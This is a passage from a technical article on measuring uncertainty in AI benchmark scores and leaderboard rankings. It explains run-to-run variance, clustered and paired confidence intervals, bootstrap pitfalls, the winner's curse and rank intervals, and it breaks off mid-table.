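About a third of the tasks flipped at every difficulty level (34%, 29% and 29%), so the medium tasks were no less stable than the rest. But the agent was less likely to repeat a success on hard tasks. It solved 11 hard tasks at least once but only one of them every time, while it solved 18 easy tasks at least once and 7 of them every time. Some tasks in the outer columns would probably flip too if the agent tried them more than three times.

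Bjarnason and colleagues analyzed ten runs on SWE-bench Verified. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on 37%. The stronger model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%, would have mixed results on 27%.

A stronger model's score can vary more from run to run, however. Mustahsan and colleagues measure consistency by the *intraclass correlation*, *V*/(*V* + *W*), the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, it rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, which they took as a sign of greater reliability. But the same data imply that GPT-5's total score varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with about 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved only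 6.6% of these questions, so its results had little room to vary.

### How single runs and best runs distort a ranking

Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points in agents' scores. If two agents with that much variation truly differ by 2 points on a fixed set of tasks, a leaderboard that runs each agent once will rank the weaker one higher about 17% of the time. If the true gap is 1 point, this happens about 32% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the leaderboard would need about 9 runs of each agent for the 2-point gap and 36 for the 1-point gap.

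One lucky task can put one configuration ahead of another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. If the group had five tasks or fewer, that one result would account for the entire lead.

Single runs also inflate the winner's score. If ten equally good agents each run once with the same standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top one will on average score 2.3 points above its true level by chance alone. The next model then has to beat that lucky score. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which requires at least five public trials of every task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

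Reporting the best of several runs creates the same bias on purpose, and it favors developers who can afford the most runs. The best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above the mean if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and 5.6 points above it if the standard deviation is 4.8, as it is for R1-Distill on AIME. If two agents are equally good, but one is scored on the best of five runs and the other on a single run, the first will lead five times out of six.

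Best scores can also make a reliable agent and an erratic one look the same. On an expense-claims task in SaaS-Bench, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model scored lower in its other runs.

The *pass@k* score is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. It suits users who can check the answers and keep a good one, such as programmers with a reliable set of tests. But it belongs in a separate ranking from single-attempt scores, since DeepSWE-preview would gain 18.5 points by reporting pass@5 instead. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting pass@k alongside the single-attempt average and the share of tasks solved in all *k* attempts.

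### The same questions every time

Rerunning a system on the same questions does not show how it would do on different ones. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would reproduce the two-question lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Wang therefore objects to error bars that come only from reruns, as in the original Terminal-Bench paper, unless those particular questions are all that matters, as with a driving test that has a published list of questions or a set of famous unsolved problems.

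Hochlehnert and colleagues report results for LIMR, a version of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training on mathematics problems. Averaged over ten runs on AIME 2024, LIMR scored 30.7% and the original 20.7%, a lead too large to attribute to the seeds. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, also averaged over ten runs, LIMR scored 7.8% and the original 8.7%.

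## Error bars for scores and for differences between scores

An error bar that allows for the choice of questions can show that a lead like LIMR's is uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard method, which treats a test's items as a random draw from an imaginary, endless supply of similar items and estimates the system's average score over that whole supply. For *n* independent items, the standard error is again *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item scores. For right-or-wrong items with mean *x̄*, this is very nearly √(*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)/*n*). The 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it. A system that gets 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 77.5% to 82.5%.

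The 95% describes the method. If many evaluators each drew a fresh test and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true average. The share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*, which researchers measure by simulation, where they know the true value.

### Questions that share a source

The formula assumes independent items, but many tests have groups of related ones, such as several questions about one passage. A system that misreads the passage may miss them all. For such groups, or *clusters*, Miller recommends a standard error from the social sciences. If *x*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, it simplifies to

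SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ (total of *x*ᵢ − *x̄* within each cluster)² )

Related deviations within a cluster add up, whereas unrelated ones tend to cancel. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a system gets all five right on 14 passages and all five wrong on the other six. It scores 70%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the clustered formula gives 10.2, the same as for 20 independent questions.

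Miller compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

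DROP's 9,622 questions are only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their error bars overlap. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both get 750 right, A alone gets 50 right, B alone gets 20 right, and both miss the remaining 180.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
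|---|---|---|
| A's score | 80.0% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| B's score | 77.0% | 74.4% to 79.6% |
| A's lead, as if they had answered different questions | 3.0 points | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| A's lead, from paired differences | 3.0 points | 1.4 to 4.6 |

The separate intervals overlap by two points, yet A's lead is statistically significant. To cancel the difficulty that both systems shared, Miller applies the standard-error formula to the paired differences instead of the scores. An equivalent formula shows how much pairing helps:

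SE² of the lead = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B

Here *r* is the correlation between the two systems' item scores, which is 0.80 in this example. The more the systems agree on which items are hard, the smaller the error.

Requiring that two systems' confidence intervals not overlap would be too strict a test for a difference even if the systems had answered different questions. Two 95% intervals of equal length stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 3.92 standard errors of one score, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level.

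The mistake of treating overlapping intervals as a tie can hide a real difference. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) scored models on about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (interval 0.181 to 0.203). The intervals overlap by more than half their length, but the newer model was significantly worse in the paired comparison. However, Li and colleagues resampled individual questions, so their intervals are too narrow if several questions depended on the same event.

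Short tests remain imprecise even with pairing. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers.

### The bootstrap, step by step

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items, but the same procedure works for almost any statistic. For the difference between two systems:

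1. Make a table with one row per item, containing both systems' scores from every run.
2. Draw *n* rows at random, with replacement. If the items come in clusters, draw whole clusters instead.
3. In some versions, also redraw the runs within each chosen item.
4. Recompute both averages and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results. The 250th and 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

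Both systems' scores stay in the same row, so the comparison remains paired.

Step 3 can make the interval too wide. The job site Indeed simulated a system that was right 70% of the time, with 200 items and five runs of each. Redrawing items with all their runs gave 95.2% coverage. Redrawing the runs as well raised coverage to 98.9% and widened the intervals by 31%, because the item averages already included the random variation between runs and the extra step counted it again.

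Leaving out step 2 is a much worse error. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a test of AI agents that operate phone apps. Each task template, or scenario, has many configurations with different data and screen designs.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
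| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The full version also redraws runs, but its intervals don't have the excess width that Indeed found. This is probably because these agents nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed at a given configuration, so there was little variation between runs to count twice. D'Oro and colleagues judged Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to be indistinguishable because their intervals overlapped, but a paired interval would have been a better check.

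The cluster bootstrap works only if there are enough clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. The bootstrap's coverage was 91% when the 40 tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because every redraw of a single repository is identical and the interval has no width. The simple formula, which ignores clusters, had 83% coverage with one repository.

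Qiu takes the missing information from earlier results. The analyst multiplies the simple interval's width by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of items from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between items from the same source. On GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each school mathematics problem, *ρ* was 0.74. With ten variants of each of ten problems, the correction made the interval 2.8 times as wide and raised its coverage from 54% to 93%. It worked less well for pass@16 scores, where coverage reached only 76%.

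### Where short tests break the formulas

On a short test, the normal interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can include impossible scores. The table shows 95% intervals for a system that gets 27 or 30 of 30 questions right.

| Method | 27 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | about 77% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
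| Bayesian | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

If a system answers every item correctly, every bootstrap resample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. But a system with a true success rate of 95% has a 21% chance of getting 30 out of 30.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every possible true success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that rate instead of the observed score.

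*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either Wilson's method or a Bayesian one. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval on large samples. The Bayesian method first assumes that all success rates between 0 and 100% are equally likely. After *c* correct and *w* wrong answers, the success rate has a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *w*) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval.

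To compare models A and B on the same questions, a computer draws 10,000 random combinations of two success rates and a correlation. It weights each combination by how well it explains four counts: questions both models got right, only A got right, only B got right, and both missed. The weighted differences between the success rates give an interval for A's lead, and the share of the total weight on combinations with A ahead gives the probability that A is better. A version for clustered questions gives each cluster its own success rate.

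Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so it was wrong 50% more often than it should have been. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%. With clustered questions, only the Bayesian version designed for clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

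These simulations favor the Bayesian method, because the true success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide on small tests, but they generally contained the true value at least as often as intervals based on the normal approximation.

The success rate may explain why Indeed's bootstrap worked well at 100 items, in apparent conflict with these results. Indeed simulated a system with a 70% success rate, and the bootstrap does worse near 0 or 100%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, a 2026 simulation study, the bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 95% when the true success rate was 95%.

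*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items. In paired comparisons of right-or-wrong answers, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for single scores and the *Bonett-Price* interval for paired ones. The Bonett-Price interval adds one each to the number of questions only A got right and the number only B got right, then applies a formula close to Miller's. Its worst-case coverage was better than that of Bowyer and colleagues' paired method.

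A long test does not always solve the problem, because a comparison depends on the items where the systems differ. Suppose A solves four items that B misses, and B solves none that A misses. Fewer than 2% of bootstrap redraws omit all four items, so the 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero and A's lead looks significant. But by the sign test, equally good systems would split four such items 4–0 in either direction 12.5% of the time. These results are almost the same whether the test has 30 items or 1,000, and the Bonett-Price interval includes zero at both lengths.

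### When one rare item outweighs the rest

The bootstrap can only redraw items that were in the test, so it does badly when the comparison depends on rare, large differences. In the earlier example, one forecaster always says 99% and a rival always says 90%. The bolder forecaster gains 0.095 in log score on the rival when the event happens and loses 2.30 when it doesn't. Suppose they forecast 30 independent events that each have a 95% chance of happening. On average, the rival scores 0.025 higher per question.

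There is a 21% chance that all 30 events happen. If they do, the bolder forecaster leads by exactly 0.095 on every question. Every redraw then gives the same result, so the interval shrinks to a single point that favors the wrong forecaster. Over all possible outcomes, the supposed 95% interval contains the true difference only 78% of the time.

If exactly one event fails to happen, the bolder forecaster leads by 0.015 per question, and the bootstrap result depends on how often each resample includes that event. About 36% of resamples omit it, so the bolder forecaster wins every question. Another 37% include it once and reproduce the original lead, and the other 26% include it at least twice and put the rival ahead. The interval runs from −0.14 to 0.10, which at least shows that either forecaster could be better, but it relies on a single miss to estimate how often such misses occur.

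BCa, a statistical correction for skewed data, estimates the skew from the same items, and it is least reliable on small, highly skewed samples, where it is most needed.

### Are the items a sample of anything?

Miller's endless supply of similar items is imaginary. Test developers usually write or select items deliberately, so calculating an error bar as if the items were a random sample may seem meaningless.

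The error bar a score needs depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. As ExecutiveGov summarizes them, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions and the second is performance on a broader population of similar ones. A claim about benchmark accuracy needs an error bar only for variation between runs. But people who use a leaderboard to choose a model will give it other tasks, so they need the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

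For a hand-picked test, Indeed suggests reading the interval as a measure of how sensitive the result is to which items are included. D'Oro and colleagues treat their 15 apps as fixed, because they chose them by hand, and redraw only what is inside each app. Their intervals therefore do not show how well an agent would do on other apps.

These intervals don't correct for biased item selection or biased grading. If an AI judge gives higher scores to one system's style, adding items will only make the wrong answer look more certain. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when the judge's agreement with human graders was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect". Arawjo proposes having people grade a random subset of the items, using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and then correcting the full results.

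### What laboratories and leaderboards report

Error bars have become more common, but many are hard to interpret. In the 2026 blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked at how several organizations present theirs.

| Organization | Error bars, according to Arawjo |
|---|---|
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, clearly labeled |
| Google DeepMind | One standard error, for a mathematics system |
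| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labeled in only two views of the data |
| Scale AI | A plus-or-minus figure, described only as a "range" |
| Anthropic | A bootstrap, without saying which interval the bars show |

Bars of one standard error on either side are about half as long as a 95% interval, so they often don't overlap even when the evidence for a difference is weak. If two systems took different tests of equal precision and their bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16.

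Anthropic's label includes the phrase "bootstrap sampling within problems". If this means resampling only the attempts at each problem, the error bars leave out item variance. In D'Oro and colleagues' simulation, error bars that left it out contained the true value 17% of the time.

Published intervals can also use the wrong formula. Miller found that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models ignored clusters in reading tests, which probably made those intervals too narrow. The report also applied the formula for right-or-wrong answers to tests with partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. Arawjo cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which did any statistical testing.

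## How often the leader stays first when the items are redrawn

The paired intervals in the previous section suit a comparison between two systems chosen before scoring. A leaderboard's winner is whichever system scores highest, and a lucky choice of items can inflate that score just as a lucky run can. Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

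### A contest between equals

A simple simulation shows how large the effect can be. Every system has a true success rate of 70% and answers 500 items independently, and the highest score wins. Over many repetitions, the results approach these values:

| Equal systems | Winner's average score | Winner's 95% interval misses the true 70% | Same system wins again on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.2% | 5% | 50% |
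| 10 | 73.2% | 22% | 10% |
| 50 | 74.6% | 72% | 2% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 92% | 1% |

The 95% interval misses the true score only 5% of the time for a system picked in advance, but nearly always for the winner among 100 systems, because that system won by being unusually lucky. The problem is smaller for real systems, which tend to get the same items wrong. If every two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score exceeds its true score by about 30% less than if the scores were independent.

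Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The weaker model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average. When they widened the gap to 10 points, this inflation, known as the winner's curse, almost disappeared. It is therefore mostly a problem when models are nearly tied, and in those cases choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the user.

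Developers face the same problem when they test several versions of a system and keep the best. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), which describes a system for assessing suicide risk, estimates that if the random error in each gain is about 0.007, picking the best of eight equally good changes could inflate the apparent gain by up to 0.014. (For eight independent errors, the average inflation would be nearer 0.010.) The system's developers normally accept a change if it wins on 80% of resamples, but they require 90% if they picked it from a large set.

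### Fourteen published leaderboards

Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks of 14 published benchmarks. On their February 2026 copy of SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries, two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 tied for first place. Each had solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and the third-placed agent had solved 394. In 5,000 redraws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed agent came first 26.4% of the time.

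Xu and colleagues estimated how much luck had raised the top score by comparing each redraw winner's score on that redraw with its score on the full test. The average excess, scaled to the size of the full test, was 0.9 points. Subtracting it lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, because the previous record was probably inflated too.

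They also grouped the systems into tiers. A tier contains neighboring systems whose rank intervals all share at least one position.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Leader's score | After correction | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
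| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| LiveBench, three areas pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |

The leader was alone in the top tier on only two of the 14 benchmarks, Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench test. LiveBench's coding, language and instruction-following parts had two, four and 19 models in their top tiers, but pooling them into one longer test left a single leader.

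The size of a tier also depends on how cautious the analyst is. These tiers use 80% rank intervals. With 95% intervals, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 systems to 24.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the winner's two scores differed by 2.4 points before the correction and by 0.7 after it. But the correction can subtract too much when one system is far ahead. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, it subtracted about 0.18 points, although the true inflation was below 0.01.

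### Why "first in 75% of redraws" can mean nothing

An ordinary bootstrap redraws from the observed items, so any luck the leader had on those items carries over into the redraws. The share of redraws in which a system comes first is therefore not the probability that it is the best.

Suppose two systems are exactly equal. Each has a 50% chance of leading on a new test. But if an analyst redraws the items of a test they have already taken, the system that led on that test will stay ahead in anywhere from 50% to 100% of the redraws, with every value in that range equally likely. The share averages 75% and is above 95% one time in ten.

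Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested bootstrap rank intervals in simulations where they knew the true ranks. The intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties, but only 66% of the time with ties. The standard is demanding when systems tie, because each tied system's interval has to include every position that the tied group occupies.

Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by making each redraw smaller than the test. Their SWE-bench redraws contain 268 tasks instead of 500, which adds noise, so a small observed gap has less effect on which system comes first. In the example of two equal systems, this lowers the average share from 75% to about 70%. The leader's share of 30.5% is therefore somewhat lower than it would be in redraws of all 500 tasks. Much smaller redraws would hide real differences. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, the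 better model came first in 97% of redraws of 268 tasks but only 81% of redraws of 41 tasks.

### A set of plausible winners

Another approach is to list every system that could be the best. Statisticians call this *multiple comparisons with the best*. A version based on paired differences and the bootstrap works as follows:

1. For one system, calculate every rival's lead over it and the standard error of that lead. Some of these leads may be negative.
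2. Redraw the items many times. In each redraw, find how far each rival's lead rises above its original value, measured in standard errors, and record the largest rise.
3. Use the 95th percentile of those largest rises as the threshold.
4. Drop the system if any rival's original lead exceeds the threshold.
5. Repeat for every other system. Those that remain are the plausible winners.

The method works because no rival is truly better than the best system, so a rival can score higher only by chance. The threshold is set so that chance eliminates the best system in about 5% of tests. If all the scores are independent and equally precise, the threshold rises from about 1.64 standard errors with one rival to about 2.42 with nine.

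*The Leaderboard Lottery* applies this method to data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, Hugging Face's ranking of freely downloadable models. The top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. Multiple comparisons with the best produced sets of models that contained the true winner at least 95% of the time, but those sets had 8 to 35 members. A simulated Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, was unstable in the same way.

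These percentages describe artificial leaderboards that resemble real ones, because nobody knows which model is truly best on a real leaderboard. They also don't measure how much worse the wrong winners were than the best model. If 20 models differ by a tenth of a point, the leader will rarely be the best, but it will be almost as good.

With enough data, a set can shrink to one system. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) computed such sets from Chatbot Arena votes. Ranking by Bradley-Terry strength left only a version of ChatGPT-4o in the set.

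### From pairwise tests to rank intervals

People choosing among systems ranked below first need a rank interval for each one. Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models, because governments publish league tables of schools and hospitals. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* (1996) is a standard reference. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites it in connection with AI leaderboards. More recently, Magne Mogstad and colleagues developed rank intervals for comparing neighborhoods by social mobility and countries by students' test results.

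The usual method tests every pair of systems and counts the significant results. With *M* systems, and first place as the best,

best plausible rank = 1 + number of systems significantly better

worst plausible rank = *M* − number of systems significantly worse

If a system on a list of ten is significantly worse than one rival and significantly better than six, its rank interval runs from second to fourth.

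Running this many tests would produce false positives, so the analyst has to make each test stricter. Holm's correction, a common choice, sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Correcting within one system's comparisons protects only that system's interval, so the analyst must correct across all pairs to protect every interval at once.

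The second guarantee requires larger differences between models when the leaderboard is long. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) analyzes 395 models, which make 155,630 ordered pairs. With that many comparisons, Holm's correction requires the clearest difference to be about five standard errors. The method of Mogstad and colleagues instead uses the bootstrap to estimate how large the largest chance difference is likely to be. It accounts for the correlations between comparisons, which Holm's correction ignores.

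### What counts as a new test

The width of a rank interval also depends on which parts of the evaluation the analyst imagines redrawing. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show this with 15 models on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. They used 100 questions from each subject and 100 prompt wordings for each question, so every model had 570,000 graded answers.

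Treating all these answers as independent separated the models cleanly. Even in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, each model's rank interval was a single position. But this result describes only the existing test, since 100 wordings of one question are not 100 independent questions. With the 57 subjects treated as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. With the prompt wordings treated as the sample, the models separated cleanly again, even with only 57 wordings. A different choice of subjects would therefore change these rankings more than a different choice of wordings.

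A buyer may want to know how a system will rank on one new task, rather than on average. To estimate this, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* builds a rank interval for every task in the benchmark and combines them into a *prediction interval*. TabArena compares 44 methods for making predictions from tables of data on 51 datasets, so each method has 51 rank intervals. As the ends of each method's prediction interval, Neuhof and Benjamini used the 13th-lowest lower limit and the 13th-highest upper limit. These settings guarantee only that the prediction interval will contain the true rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time. Adding datasets does not make the interval narrower, because it describes how much a method's rank varies from one dataset to the next.

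#### The wording of the prompt

Averaging over 100 wordings hides how much a single wording can matter. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to multiple-choice tests, such as reordering the answer options, moved models by up to eight leaderboard positions.

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The standard leaderboard for these models lets developers choose their own prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 prompts per task on six models and 11 tasks, then redrew the tasks and prompts together 1,000 times. They ranked the models by *Borda count*, which gives a model points on each task for the rivals it beats.

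With the default prompts, KaLM and Qwen3 had mean ranks of 1.46 and 1.54, each with a 90% interval from first to second place. The model multilingual-e5-large came third in nearly every redraw. The prompts stayed fixed, so these ranks varied only with the choice of tasks.

The smallest model, bge-small, had a mean rank of 5.6 when all six models used their default prompts. Its mean rank improved to 4.2 when it used its best prompt on each task and the other five kept their defaults. When the other five used their worst prompts instead, its mean rank was 1.2. All six models could reach the top this way. Developers can't impose bad prompts on rivals, so this is an upper limit on what they could gain by choosing prompts, but a researcher who runs all the models for a comparison does control every prompt.

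#### The source of the items

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 27 teams built systems to find false statements in AI descriptions of images. Each of the four languages had a test set of about 1,200 descriptions, which the organizers redrew 25,000 times. On the measure that also requires naming the type of error, the top English team, TÜRKSAT, had a mean rank of 2.9 and an interval from first to tenth. The Chinese leader, vroom-vroom, had a mean rank of 2.0 and an interval from first to seventh. Redrawing existing items cannot show how the rankings would change with a different kind of item.

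The Chinese ranking was the most stable of the four in these redraws, but it depended most on where the descriptions came from. Some descriptions were randomly chosen AI outputs, and people wrote others with deliberate errors. The correlation between the teams' ranks on these two kinds was 0.58 in Chinese, 0.68 in English and at least 0.80 in French and Italian. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the English ranks were so uncertain because English scores were the lowest, which meant chance had more effect on the order.

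### When the leader stays first

In FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 redraws of the questions, and GPT-5 ranked second 99.1% of the time. FutureSearch used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 forecasting questions about news, business and technology from the last three months of 2025, then tested five models on them. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, followed by GPT-5 (0.149), GPT-5 Mini (0.155), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.165) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.179).

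GPT-5 stayed ahead of GPT-5 Mini often enough, with a lead of 0.006, to suggest that the standard error of the lead was roughly 0.0025. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 0.015 was about six times that standard error. If the same standard error applies to all the comparisons, it gives an estimate of how often a leader would have stayed first in other circumstances.

| Questions | Lead over closest rivals | Number of rivals that close | Leader stays first |
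|---|---|---|---|
| 1,499 | 0.015 | 1 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 1 | about 94% |
| 1,499 | 0.001 | 1 | about 65% |
| 1,499 | 0.001 | 10 | about 20% |

The result was stable mainly because the lead was large, but also because the test was long and there were few contenders. Even with 1,499 questions, a near-tie would have stayed unresolved, and many near-equal rivals would have made first place much less certain.

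Redrawing the questions doesn't settle two doubts about this result. FutureSearch's agents could propose up to seven questions from one news article, so some questions may not be independent. The system that resolved the questions used three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker, and made four errors on 100 questions that an expert checked. If Gemini 3 Pro misreads some questions the same way when forecasting and when resolving them, its score would be too good in every redraw.

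*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) evaluates four models' research proposals using 1,200 pairwise comparisons, divided into 200 groups. The comparisons within each group cover the same literature, so the paper accounts for their relatedness by redrawing whole groups. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 11% to 27% compared with redrawing single comparisons, but the four models finished in the same order in all 10,000 redraws.

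A leaderboard can also have a stable upper group without a clear winner. *What Comes Next?* (2026) ranks 32 combinations of AI models that continue a story in text, pictures and sound. In 20,000 redraws, the leader's margin over second place was 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05, so either could be better. But 12 combinations used one of three large language models to direct the other models in the combination, and each of these 12 beat each of the remaining 20. All 240 differences were statistically significant after Holm's correction for every possible pair.

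## Removing votes to see whether the leader changes

A deletion test searches for the smallest group of votes whose removal would put another system first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena and several other leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader.

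For a plain average, sorting the items by their paired differences gives the exact answer. Ratings are harder because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the strengths together. If A loses to C, A's strength falls and C's rises, which makes B's wins over C count for more. A computer can't try every combination either, because there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from 57,477 and more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57, according to *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026).

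### Finding the votes

Huang and colleagues adapted the approximation that Broderick and colleagues had developed for economics studies, known as *approximate maximum influence perturbation*. To see whether model B could overtake model A, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. The calculation uses *θ*, the natural logarithm of a model's strength, so A leads if *θ*_A − *θ*_B is positive.
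2. Estimate how much the removal of each single vote would change that difference.
3. Pick the votes whose removal would reduce A's lead the most. They can come from any comparison, including those without A or B.
4. Add up the estimates. If the total is larger than A's lead, refit the model without those votes and check that B really comes out ahead.

The estimate in step 2 comes from calculus. Every vote starts with a weight of 1, and the analyst works out how fast the ratings would change if one vote's weight fell slightly. Extending that slope in a straight line down to a weight of zero gives the estimated effect of removing the vote. If the opponents' strengths stay fixed, the formula is simple:

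effect of one vote on *θ*_A ≈ SE² × (*y* − *p*)

Here *y* is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, *p* is the fitted probability that A would win, and SE is the standard error of *θ*_A. The full version also tracks the effect on every other model.

If A had a 90% chance of winning, a win adds 0.1 × SE² to its rating and a loss subtracts 0.9 × SE². Upsets therefore have the most influence. A single vote also changes a model's rating more when the model has few votes, because its standard error is larger.

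To test whether the top *k* models could change, the analyst compares each model inside the group with each one outside it. The analyst starts with the closest pair and stops at the first reversal. On about 50,000 votes, Huang and colleagues could check first place and the top five in under three minutes on a personal computer.

The last step is an exact refit, so nobody has to trust the approximation. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that users can drop the listed votes and rerun the ranking themselves. The refit also shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the one found.

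### How many votes it took

Huang and colleagues tested seven sets of AI comparisons, plus two sets of sports results to see whether the problem was specific to AI. The basketball data cover all NBA seasons for the 50 teams with the most games. The tennis data cover matches between top male players from 2020 to 2024.

| Data | Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
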